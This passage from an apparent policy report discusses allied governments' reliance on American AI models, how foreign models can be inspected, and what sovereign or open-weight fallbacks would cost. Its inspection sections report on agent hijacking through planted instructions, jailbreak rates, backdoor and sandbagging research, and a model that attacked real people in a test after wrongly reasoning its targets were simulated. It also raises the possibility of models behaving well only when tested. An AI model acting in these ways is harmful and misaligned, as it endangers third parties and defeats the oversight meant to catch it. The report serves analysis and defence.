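Others think Washington has found a tool it will use again. Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls. In July, a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers had learned his bureau could restrict who receives a model if they did not follow the president's June order. Anthropic promised earlier access and more joint testing after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the company was preparing to go public, which gave it another reason to avoid a second confrontation.

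The two readings predict different things, although they agree on the most visible one.

| | If June was an aberration | If Washington will reuse the power | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide shutdowns | No more, because they cost too much | Rare, because the threat is usually enough | No second one known by early December 2026 |
| New models | Companies choose when to release them | Companies delay or limit releases on request | OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 |
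| Early users | Companies choose them | Officials approve them | CNBC reports official control; the White House denies approving releases |
| Rules | Public and the same for every company | Secret or decided case by case | Framework finished in August, still unpublished |
| Allies | Access alongside American customers | Later access, on American terms | American institutions regained Mythos first |

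The absence of another shutdown is therefore poor evidence that the danger has passed, because Commerce has no need to send a letter if companies do what officials ask before release. The other rows are better evidence, and most support the second reading, though some are based on a single launch or on unnamed sources. The worldwide shutdown does look like an improvised mistake, but the practice of deciding who gets a new model, and when, has lasted longer and met less resistance.

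This power will probably outlast this administration too, because many of the order's critics want the government to have some version of it. Anthropic said in its statement of protest that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review. Rasser proposes an agency that could order emergency measures after a 72-hour review but would have to justify them in writing within 30 days. These proposals would make arbitrary orders less likely and help foreign customers see what Washington was doing. But they would also give the power a firmer legal basis, and a foreign ministry could still lose access to a model within days.

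How much a cutoff would hurt depends on the model. Fable had been public for three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so hardly any government can have built an essential service on it, and the older Claude models already in use kept running. The June case is good evidence that Washington will act against a new model without warning its allies. It is much weaker evidence about whether Washington would switch off a model that allied hospitals and tax offices had relied on for two years. Such an order would do far more damage to both the allies and the United States' reputation, and officials would have had longer to find the model's dangers before anyone depended on it.

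The most likely problem for an allied government is therefore late or conditional access to the newest models. This matters most in cyber defence, where a few weeks' delay can leave a flaw open to attackers who already know about it. The sudden loss of an established model is less likely, but neither case gives a sound basis for quantifying the risk. A government that keeps an older model in service while it tests the new one would have lost little in June, but it would need another model if an order covered both.

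## Can a foreign model be inspected?

A government that keeps its access to a foreign model still has to decide how far to trust the model's answers. Britain faced a similar question with Huawei's equipment, and had staff at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) read the source code and attack the product. A similar centre for AI could test whether a model writes insecure code, can be tricked or gives slanted answers, and American and British officials already do some of this testing. But the centre could not read a model as HCSEC read Huawei's code, because a model's weights contain no readable instructions.

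### Source code and weights

HCSEC's inspectors could count the unsafe functions in Huawei's source code and tell the company which lines to change. Programmers don't write a model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that computers adjust during training until the model's output fits the training text and scores well by the developer's standards. To answer a prompt, the computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights in many layers of arithmetic, and picks a likely next fragment of text. A model may tend to write worse code for one kind of customer even though no line in the file specifies this, and the developer may not know.

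Inspectors can examine a foreign model in two ways. They can test its behaviour by sending it prompts and studying the answers, even when the model runs on someone else's servers. They can also measure what happens inside the model as it computes an answer and try to link those measurements to ideas or plans. This second kind of research, called interpretability, requires the model's weights or the developer's help.

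| Step | Huawei's equipment | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the product | Source code, hardware and build tools from Huawei | Weights, if the developer publishes or licenses them; otherwise access over a network |
| Read it | Staff and scanning tools look for known mistakes | Possible only for the software around the model |
| Test it | Malformed messages; attacks on a copy of an operator's network | Large sets of prompts; simulated office work; attempts to mislead the model |
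| Match the tested version to the running one | Rebuild the product from source and compare | Simple for weights on the government's machines; difficult for a hosted model |
| Check a repair | Read the changed code and test again | Repeat all the tests, because retraining can change unrelated behaviour |

AI models are in some ways easier to inspect than Huawei's code was. A small team can automatically test a model on tens of thousands of prompts. Once a developer has published the weights, any university or company can examine the same file, whereas few people outside Huawei and the UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) ever saw Huawei's code. But the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, so a clean result covers only the prompts inspectors tried and others much like them.

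Every AI product includes some ordinary software, such as the program that loads the weights and the connections that let the model read email or search a database. Inspectors can review this part as they would any other software.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

HCSEC struggled for years to show that Huawei's products were built from the source code it had inspected. A government that holds a model's weights can avoid that problem, because the file its inspectors test is the same file that runs. A standard calculation reduces a file of any size to a short string called a hash, and changing a single number in the file changes the hash. Inspectors can record the hash of the version they approved and use it to check that every ministry runs that version.

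Inspectors cannot tell from a matching hash how the developer made the model. The closest thing a model has to source code is its training data and the programs and settings the developer used. To rebuild a frontier model, inspectors would need all of these, which developers rarely release in full, and an enormous amount of computing power. Even then, small differences in the order of the calculations would probably produce slightly different weights. So outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word for what it trained a model on.

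The way an operator runs the weights also affects the answers. To save memory, operators often round the numbers to fewer digits, which can make a model slightly worse. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that it used a rounded version because Z.ai appeared to serve the same one to its customers. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. The assessment also warns that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on security, so a ministry using that service could not rely on CAISI's findings alone.

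A hosted product includes the model's weights, instructions that the customer does not see, and filters that block some requests. The provider can change any of these overnight and can give different customers different versions. In its tests of ability, CAISI used versions of three American models with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. This was sensible, and CAISI disclosed it, but it shows that an inspector and a ministry can get different products under the same model name.

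Customers can test statistically for such differences. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University compared answers from commercial services running Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Of 31 services, 11 gave measurably different answers. Some of those companies may only have rounded the weights or chosen other settings. The method also needs a trusted copy of the model, which nobody outside the company normally has if the model is closed.

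A government that doesn't have a hosted model's weights could save the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts on the day it approves the model, then repeat the prompts every week. This would show that something had changed, but not what or why. A dishonest provider could recognise the inspectors' account and answer it with the approved version. Signed statements from confidential-computing chips are a better check, if the provider agrees to use them.

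### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), the staff ran DeepSeek's published weights themselves instead of using the company's service, so filters on that service could not have influenced the results.

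The security tests were the most relevant to a government. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to try to make the agent obey them instead of its user. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' passwords. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that V3.1 produced fraudulent emails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts, compared with none for the leading American model. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

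CAISI tested for political slant with 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. Ticong reports that V3.1 repeated misleading Communist Party claims in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

Lutnick said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A French or Indian official could say the same of American models. CAISI's numbers are more trustworthy than his conclusion, because anyone can download the same weights and repeat the tests. But the numbers apply only to the models tested, not to Chinese models in general. When CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, it tried the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks in each scenario, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 was still easier to hijack than closed American models when CAISI developed attacks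 specifically for it. Z.ai and DeepSeek are subject to the same Chinese laws, so DeepSeek's weakness probably came from how much work the company put into security.

CAISI's later reports also show why a government may need its own testers. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Tests in English alone would have missed most of the slant, and these figures don't show how the model answers in other languages, such as Polish or Vietnamese.

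Developers' own scores can also mislead. DeepSeek's published results suggested that its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the American leaders when it appeared in April 2026, but CAISI put the gap at about eight months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and two of its problem sets were not public, which made it much harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. On one of the private sets, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

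### Less secure code for Tibet

CrowdStrike, an American cyber security company, studied whether politically sensitive words affected the code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Its researchers also used the published weights. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks, each combined with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a bank, a hospital in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The researchers sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

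When the prompt did not say who would use the code or where, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 per cent contained severe flaws. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In one trial the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur group, and R1 built one with an account management page that anyone could open without logging in. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

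The effect is real enough to worry about but smaller than it may sound. Each description received 250 answers, so the Tibet figure means 68 flawed answers instead of the roughly 48 expected at the normal rate. With 120 descriptions compared against the baseline, about six would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance alone. But chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, because the descriptions that stood out were ones that Chinese censors dislike, and a smaller model derived from R1 often showed the pattern more strongly. CrowdStrike used another AI model to grade the code. A human checked 85 of the grades, and the AI grader identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

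R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could see that it sometimes drew up a full technical plan and then refused in one sentence. They ran the model without a filter, so the refusals must have come from its weights.

### Censorship, carelessness and sabotage

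CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to treat certain groups as bad, and this may have affected the code it writes. Other researchers have found that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation and says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

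The US House Select Committee on the CCP was less cautious, stating in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek covertly manipulates its results to fit party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. CAISI's tests support the claim that the answers lean towards the party line, and the refusals over Falun Gong look deliberate. But a developer may obey censorship law at home without trying to weaken foreign computer systems, and the published findings of CAISI and CrowdStrike contain no evidence that DeepSeek tried to do so.

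| Test result | Likeliest explanation | What would suggest sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are easy to hijack | Too little security training | A weakness that only one attacker knows how to use |
| Answers follow the party line | Deliberate training to satisfy Chinese law | Slanted advice on subjects the law does not cover |
| Worse code for disfavoured groups | Side effect of political training | The same exploitable flaw, repeatedly, in code for valuable targets |

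How a ministry should respond to a flaw depends greatly on what caused it. Reporting the flaw may lead a careless developer to fix it, but would show a hostile one which flaws inspectors can find.

### Looking for planted behaviour

CAISI has since become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks assessing the possibility of "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. This is harder than its published assessment of GLM-5.2, which covers ability, safeguards and resistance to attack but not planted behaviour. There is no known public evidence that a state has planted a hidden behaviour in a widely used model. Most of what researchers know about such behaviour comes from models they tampered with themselves.

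In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported that standard safety training had failed to remove hidden behaviours from their test models. This matters to a government that hopes an American company can remove such behaviours from a Chinese model by retraining it. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had proved that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, a dishonest trainer could give a model a weakness that no practical amount of outside testing would reveal. The proof rules out a test that could clear every model, though it doesn't show that anyone has planted such a weakness in a language model.

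Auditors can find a model's hidden goal, and they do better with more access. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send prompts to the model, and it failed. A ministry using a hosted model is in the fourth team's position. A government that downloads open weights has more access, but it seldom gets the training data that the successful teams had.

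In December 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues described an exercise at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which one team trained models to do badly on purpose in tests of ability. A second team could not reliably tell these models from honest ones. A little further training revealed the hidden ability most consistently, but it also improved some honest models, which caused false alarms. Testers need the weights, or the provider's cooperation, to retrain a model in this way.

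Interpretability researchers in 2026 have developed new tools and, perhaps more usefully, ways to measure how well those tools work. In February, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that searches open-weight models for signs of a planted backdoor without knowing in advance what triggers it. They tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 is 200 times larger. They also warned that the scanner would not catch every kind of backdoor.

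The same month, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as a secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models about these behaviours does not reveal them. An automated investigator with interpretability tools sometimes did better than one without them, but it did best with tools that generated many varied prompts. Its success also varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. For now, interpretability can give inspectors leads, but it cannot show that a model has no hidden behaviours.

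A model's written reasoning can mislead inspectors too. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models, and advises testers to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model appears to believe that nothing in the test is real. In a search for sabotage, the greater worry is the opposite one, that a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

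### Washington asks to test first

The British government founded AISI in 2023, and it has since tested many leading American models before their release, by agreement with the companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. It relies on their goodwill, which was not enough in September 2026.

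Early that month Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said that only certain American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to include more partners. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

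Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and adds that a British official confirmed the report. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said the requirement applied "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. But British testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or the American government had not previously enforced it against Britain.

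The administration reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American companies could again give AISI early access. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister. Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, but Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), called it a request. Neither the president's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented on the reversal.

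The stated reason was not hostile, and an American government could reasonably want to repair its own networks before others learned what a new model could do. But Britain's right to inspect had turned out to depend on the American government as well as on the companies. Parliament could require developers by law to submit models before selling them in Britain, which would help with a reluctant company. But if the American government objected, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments or stay out of the British market.

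Published weights avoid this problem. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together in 2026. They did not need permission from Beijing because Moonshot had released the weights. Britain can therefore inspect some models from China, which it distrusts, more freely than closed models from the United States, its closest ally.

### What a model review centre would need

A centre would need the weights, or supervised access to them. Companies that keep their weights secret will worry about theft, so inspectors might have to work on isolated machines at the developer's premises, much as Microsoft once let officials read Windows code in secure rooms. The agreement should let inspectors measure the model's internal activity and retrain a copy. The provider's home government should also consent in writing, because a promise from the company alone would not have protected AISI in September.

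The centre itself has to be safe. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of each test and a review of how the institute designs tests, with help from the NCSC. AISI had resumed most of its work by October. Staffing may be less of an obstacle than it was for HCSEC, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies.

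Inspectors also need a fixed version to test. For a hosted model, the provider would have to specify the weights, hidden instructions, filters and settings, and keep that combination available for an agreed period. Otherwise the centre could spend two months testing a model that the ministry no longer uses.

The provider should give notice before changing any part of the system. A new filter might need only a short set of repeat tests, but new weights would need a full evaluation, because inspectors cannot tell how a model's behaviour has changed by comparing its weights, the way they could compare two versions of Huawei's code. But if criminals discover a jailbreak, the provider should block it the same day and let the centre test the repair afterwards. Cyber defence teams may reasonably prefer a new model that has not been fully tested to an old one that misses the latest attacks.

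Checks have to continue while the model is in use. *Hawkish AI?*, a study in which the Washington think tank CSIS tested DeepSeek's advice on foreign policy, recommends that national security organisations evaluate models continuously. CrowdStrike advises companies to test an AI agent in the setting where it will work, because general benchmarks are not enough. A centre could send test prompts through ordinary ministry accounts, making them harder for the provider to tell from normal use, and compare the answers with those from the approved version. Ministries can also scan code the model writes for flaws before running it, and log what its agents do. These checks catch both accidental and deliberate harm, and no foreign company or government has to agree to them.

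## Is a national or open-weight fallback good enough?

Even a government that inspects a foreign model carefully needs another model to run if it loses access to the first or stops trusting it. Ministers often call preparing this fallback "building sovereign AI", a phrase that covers three projects whose costs can differ a thousandfold. A country can train a frontier model, adapt an open-weight model that somebody else trained, or run a finished model on its own machines, and a fallback requires only the last.

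### Training, adapting and running

Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a current frontier training programme in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. Such a programme needs a cluster of about 100,000 chips, which costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Some of these figures are rough and come from a single consultancy. The growth in costs is a bigger obstacle than their current level. The cost of the final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, and at that rate a country that matched the leaders this year would need about 12 times as much money to match them again in two years.

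Better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months, which cuts it by a factor of about 23 over three years. A determined government can therefore build a model roughly as good as the ones the leading developers had a few years ago.

The computing needed to train South Korea's A.X K1 model would have cost about $5 million to $8 million, at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. According to CNAS, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained the 519-billion-parameter model on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, or 1.8 million to 2.7 million chip-hours. Staff, data and failed experiments are extra, and can easily cost more than the final training run.

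Adapting, or fine-tuning, a model means continuing its training on a fairly small set of examples, such as a ministry's past translations. The model has already learned grammar and a great deal about the world, so it needs far less data than one trained from scratch. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national model of this kind would cost single-digit millions of dollars. Fine-tuning can teach a model legal vocabulary or a neglected language, but it rarely makes the model much better at hard reasoning. The government also has to repeat the work when it moves to a newer base model.

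Running a model costs the least. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 fit in eight servers. At an assumed $400,000 per server, they would cost $3.2 million before networking, cooling, staff and spares. They would draw roughly 100 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of what a frontier cluster needs. Eight servers can serve only a limited number of officials at once, so Woodward and Rogoyski budget tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars for machines that could support a whole government and its critical infrastructure.

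| Project | Hardware | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | About 100,000 chips | $3–5 billion for the cluster; hundreds of millions per model |
| Train a smaller model from scratch | 1,000–1,500 chips for ten weeks | $5–8 million in computing, plus staff and data |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Much less than training from scratch | Single-digit millions |
| Run the largest open-weight model | At least 64 chips | About $3 million for one set |
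| Run models for a whole government | Several such sets | Tens to low hundreds of millions |

A model with free weights can still be expensive to use. When Kimi K3 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that it cost about $1 per task, roughly the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.04. Those prices come from companies that keep their chips busy day and night. A ministry whose reserve chips sit idle for most of the year would pay far more per task.

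### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, British and American government testers used two kinds of task to measure how well Kimi K3 could attack computer systems (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into an attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code on the victim's machine.

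Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged probably the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, scored 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 did not reach the last and most serious stage on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20.

The other task was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the path once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times.

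The testers called the assessment preliminary, and it has several weaknesses. They tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Their overall cyber score for the model rests on ExploitBench alone. The test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included an attack path. The model succeeded in one of only ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

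As in CAISI's own tests, the American models ran with safeguards switched off, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For a customer without special access, the practical gap between them is probably smaller than the gap in scores.

More fundamentally, the tests measure skill at attack, while a government wants a fallback model mainly for defence. The skills overlap when a security team has to prove that a flaw is dangerous before it orders an emergency repair. They overlap much less in sorting alerts or reading logs, which neither test covers. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that much of this everyday defensive work does not need a frontier model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its model-sharing platform in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it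 didn't*. One incident does not prove much, but the company found the model useful during a real attack.

### The gap at the end of 2026

Researchers usually measure the gap in months by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, gave models 70 short security tasks and found GLM-5.2 level with closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long plan, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

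Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest estimate of the lag on cyber tasks, six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October. It uses different tests from AISI's, so it does not show that the gap has grown since July. On general ability, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months between January and May 2026, compared with about three months in an estimate from October 2025. The results depend heavily on the tests, as CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro showed.

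A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability, because progress is uneven. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, AISI saw some of the biggest jumps in cyber skill since its testing began. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would make the same leap. By late October, open models had made part of that leap. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working one-click attacks, for about $1,000 each. This task is easier than ExploitBench in one respect, since a published fix shows the attacker where the flaw is, but the result still makes the July scores look dated. The progress is mixed news for a dependent state, because attackers can download the same models it would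 fall back on.

Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a mid-November comparison of open-weight models, gives each model one score for general work, based on nine tests that include office tasks, programming and science. The last column below shows how many 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chips would hold the model's weights at one byte per parameter, though serving users takes more chips.

| Model | Developer's country | Score | Parameters | H100s to hold the weights |
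|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 | 2.8 trillion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 33 | 552 billion | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 32 | 753 billion | 10 |
| Inkling 2 Small | United States | 31 | 594 billion | 8 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 | 1.1 trillion | 14 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | China | 20 | 27 billion | 1 |
| K2 Horizon | United Arab Emirates | 18 | 375 billion | 5 |
| Beam 1.0 | United States | 18 | 501 billion | 7 |

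The comparison leaves out closed models. In September, Artificial Analysis used an older version of the index to score the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, at 53 each, and the third-best open model, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, at 42. The two versions of the index use different tests, so scores from one can't be directly compared with scores from the other.

A government that accepts Chinese weights and can afford the chips can run a Chinese model that is well ahead of every other open-weight option. A government that refuses Chinese weights gives up that lead but loses almost nothing at the next level down, where Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, is within two points of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models. The US government could stop Thinking Machines from publishing a successor, but it could not switch off a copy already running in Lisbon. At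 the cheap end, a Chinese model that fits on a single chip outscores K2 Horizon, a model more than ten times its size.

### What national programmes have produced

Mistral has the best result of any developer outside the United States and China in that comparison, and unlike most national projects it sells to customers around the world. Mistral Large 4 would be a respectable backup for office work. But it scored 26, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Inkling 2 Small scored 31, so a European government that chose it over either of them for political reasons would get a weaker model. Leicht's plan to use Mistral as a joint European fallback would therefore give up some capability in exchange for control over future versions, which a French company is less likely to lose permission to supply.

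Canada has backed Cohere, which concentrates on business software rather than trying to top the model rankings. In December 2024 the government promised the company up to C$240 million for computing power, and Cohere used the American firm CoreWeave to run the data centre. Cohere designed its 2025 model, Command A, to run on two chips. This suits a fallback, because a ministry can keep two chips ready much more easily than 64.

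Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They published the training data and code as well as the weights, so outsiders can check how they made it. Apertus is far behind the leading models in general ability. But CNAS reports that the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and that the adapted model translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout. Japan's Digital Agency also gives civil servants a translation model, developed by the Tokyo company Preferred Networks.

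Lack of computing power does not fully explain why Apertus is so far behind. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each fragment of training text. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion fragments, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which was only months behind the leading American models when it came out in January 2026. (Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4, an American model from 2025, is about 80 times higher.) Moonshot therefore got much more out of a similar amount of computing. Part of the reason is that Kimi uses only some of its parameters for each fragment. Better data, further training in reasoning and experience probably explain much of the rest. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise argue that a government cannot simply buy the know-how that the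 leading laboratories have accumulated.

South Korea takes independence most seriously. Its science ministry runs a competition for models trained from scratch, and in January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver, whose entry reused part of a Chinese model to process images. SK Telecom's A.X K1, which anyone may use, change and redistribute, took about a third as much computing as Kimi K2.5 by the same rule of thumb. India has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. Woodward and Rogoyski describe its Sarvam models, which were trained on Indian languages, as already in use in health and education. India aims to serve people whom the large American models serve badly, and a general ranking measures that poorly.

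The Gulf states have the least to show for what they have spent. The United Arab Emirates has produced two families of open models, Falcon and K2, and the latest K2 ties for the lowest score in the table above. Saudi Arabia's state company, HUMAIN, plans more than $100 billion of investment and 2,200 megawatts of data centres, so its results are mostly still to come. Both countries' spending is doing more to give them a place in the American supply chain than to end their dependence on it.

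Britain is starting with computing capacity. Its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, around a thirtieth of what a frontier cluster needs, and a £750 million successor is due in 2030. A group of British firms is using Isambard-AI to train an open-weight national model, planned for release in late 2026. As of early December, no test results are known.

Some useful parts of an AI system are small enough for almost any country to build from scratch. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the University of Waterloo in Canada trained a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. The team used public data and did most of the work on a handful of chips, and its model competed with rerankers built on other people's weights. The team calls a model fully open and sovereign only if outsiders could rebuild it from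 public data and code. Nearly every open-weight model fails that test, as does anything adapted from one. But the team does not expect to replace frontier models soon, and its early systems will probably combine a closed model from a large company with small parts of its own.

### Foreign partners and American chips

CNAS counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries. Of these, 59 per cent build infrastructure, 32 per cent build models and 9 per cent assemble data. About half of the projects added since January 2026 disclose no foreign partner. Yet Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China that uses no American technology. Ten governments account for about 90 per cent of disclosed investment, though the total mixes money already spent with plans that may never happen.

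For a fallback, dependence on American chips is less urgent than dependence on an American service, because a chip already in a government data centre keeps working after an export ban. The government would lose access to replacements, larger machines and perhaps software support, but the effects would build over years, leaving time to find other suppliers. The main alternative is Chinese chips, which a country that fears the US reaction may not want. A state would not have that time if it relied on chips it had not yet received, or on a domestic cloud operated by an American company.

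Almost all the models that countries adapt are foreign too. Meta's Llama is the base for 14 of the 25 projects that disclose their base model. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates now use Alibaba's Qwen. Training from scratch is becoming more common and accounts for about 40 per cent of national model projects, but roughly two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

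### Will companies keep publishing weights?

The case for an open-weight reserve assumes that companies will keep giving away expensive models, a practice that can change quickly. National programmes chose Meta's Llama as a base because it was free and good, but Epoch AI lists Meta's flagship of April 2026, Muse Spark, as available only as a hosted service. Those programmes still have the Llama weights they downloaded, but they will probably have to go to another supplier for a stronger base.

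Chinese companies have so far moved towards openness, though not steadily. Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service in the spring, but by September it had published a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under its own licence after the joint test. Moonshot had followed it with K3.1 Pro by November. Free models win these companies users abroad who might hesitate to send data to a server in China. The companies could have less reason to give models away if they became strong enough to charge for access, or if their investors demanded profits.

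The US government has also tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. A company with too few chips to serve foreign customers has a reason to publish its weights, since users then supply their own machines. But it also needs chips to train its next model. The most likely result is that good Chinese models keep coming, but more slowly.

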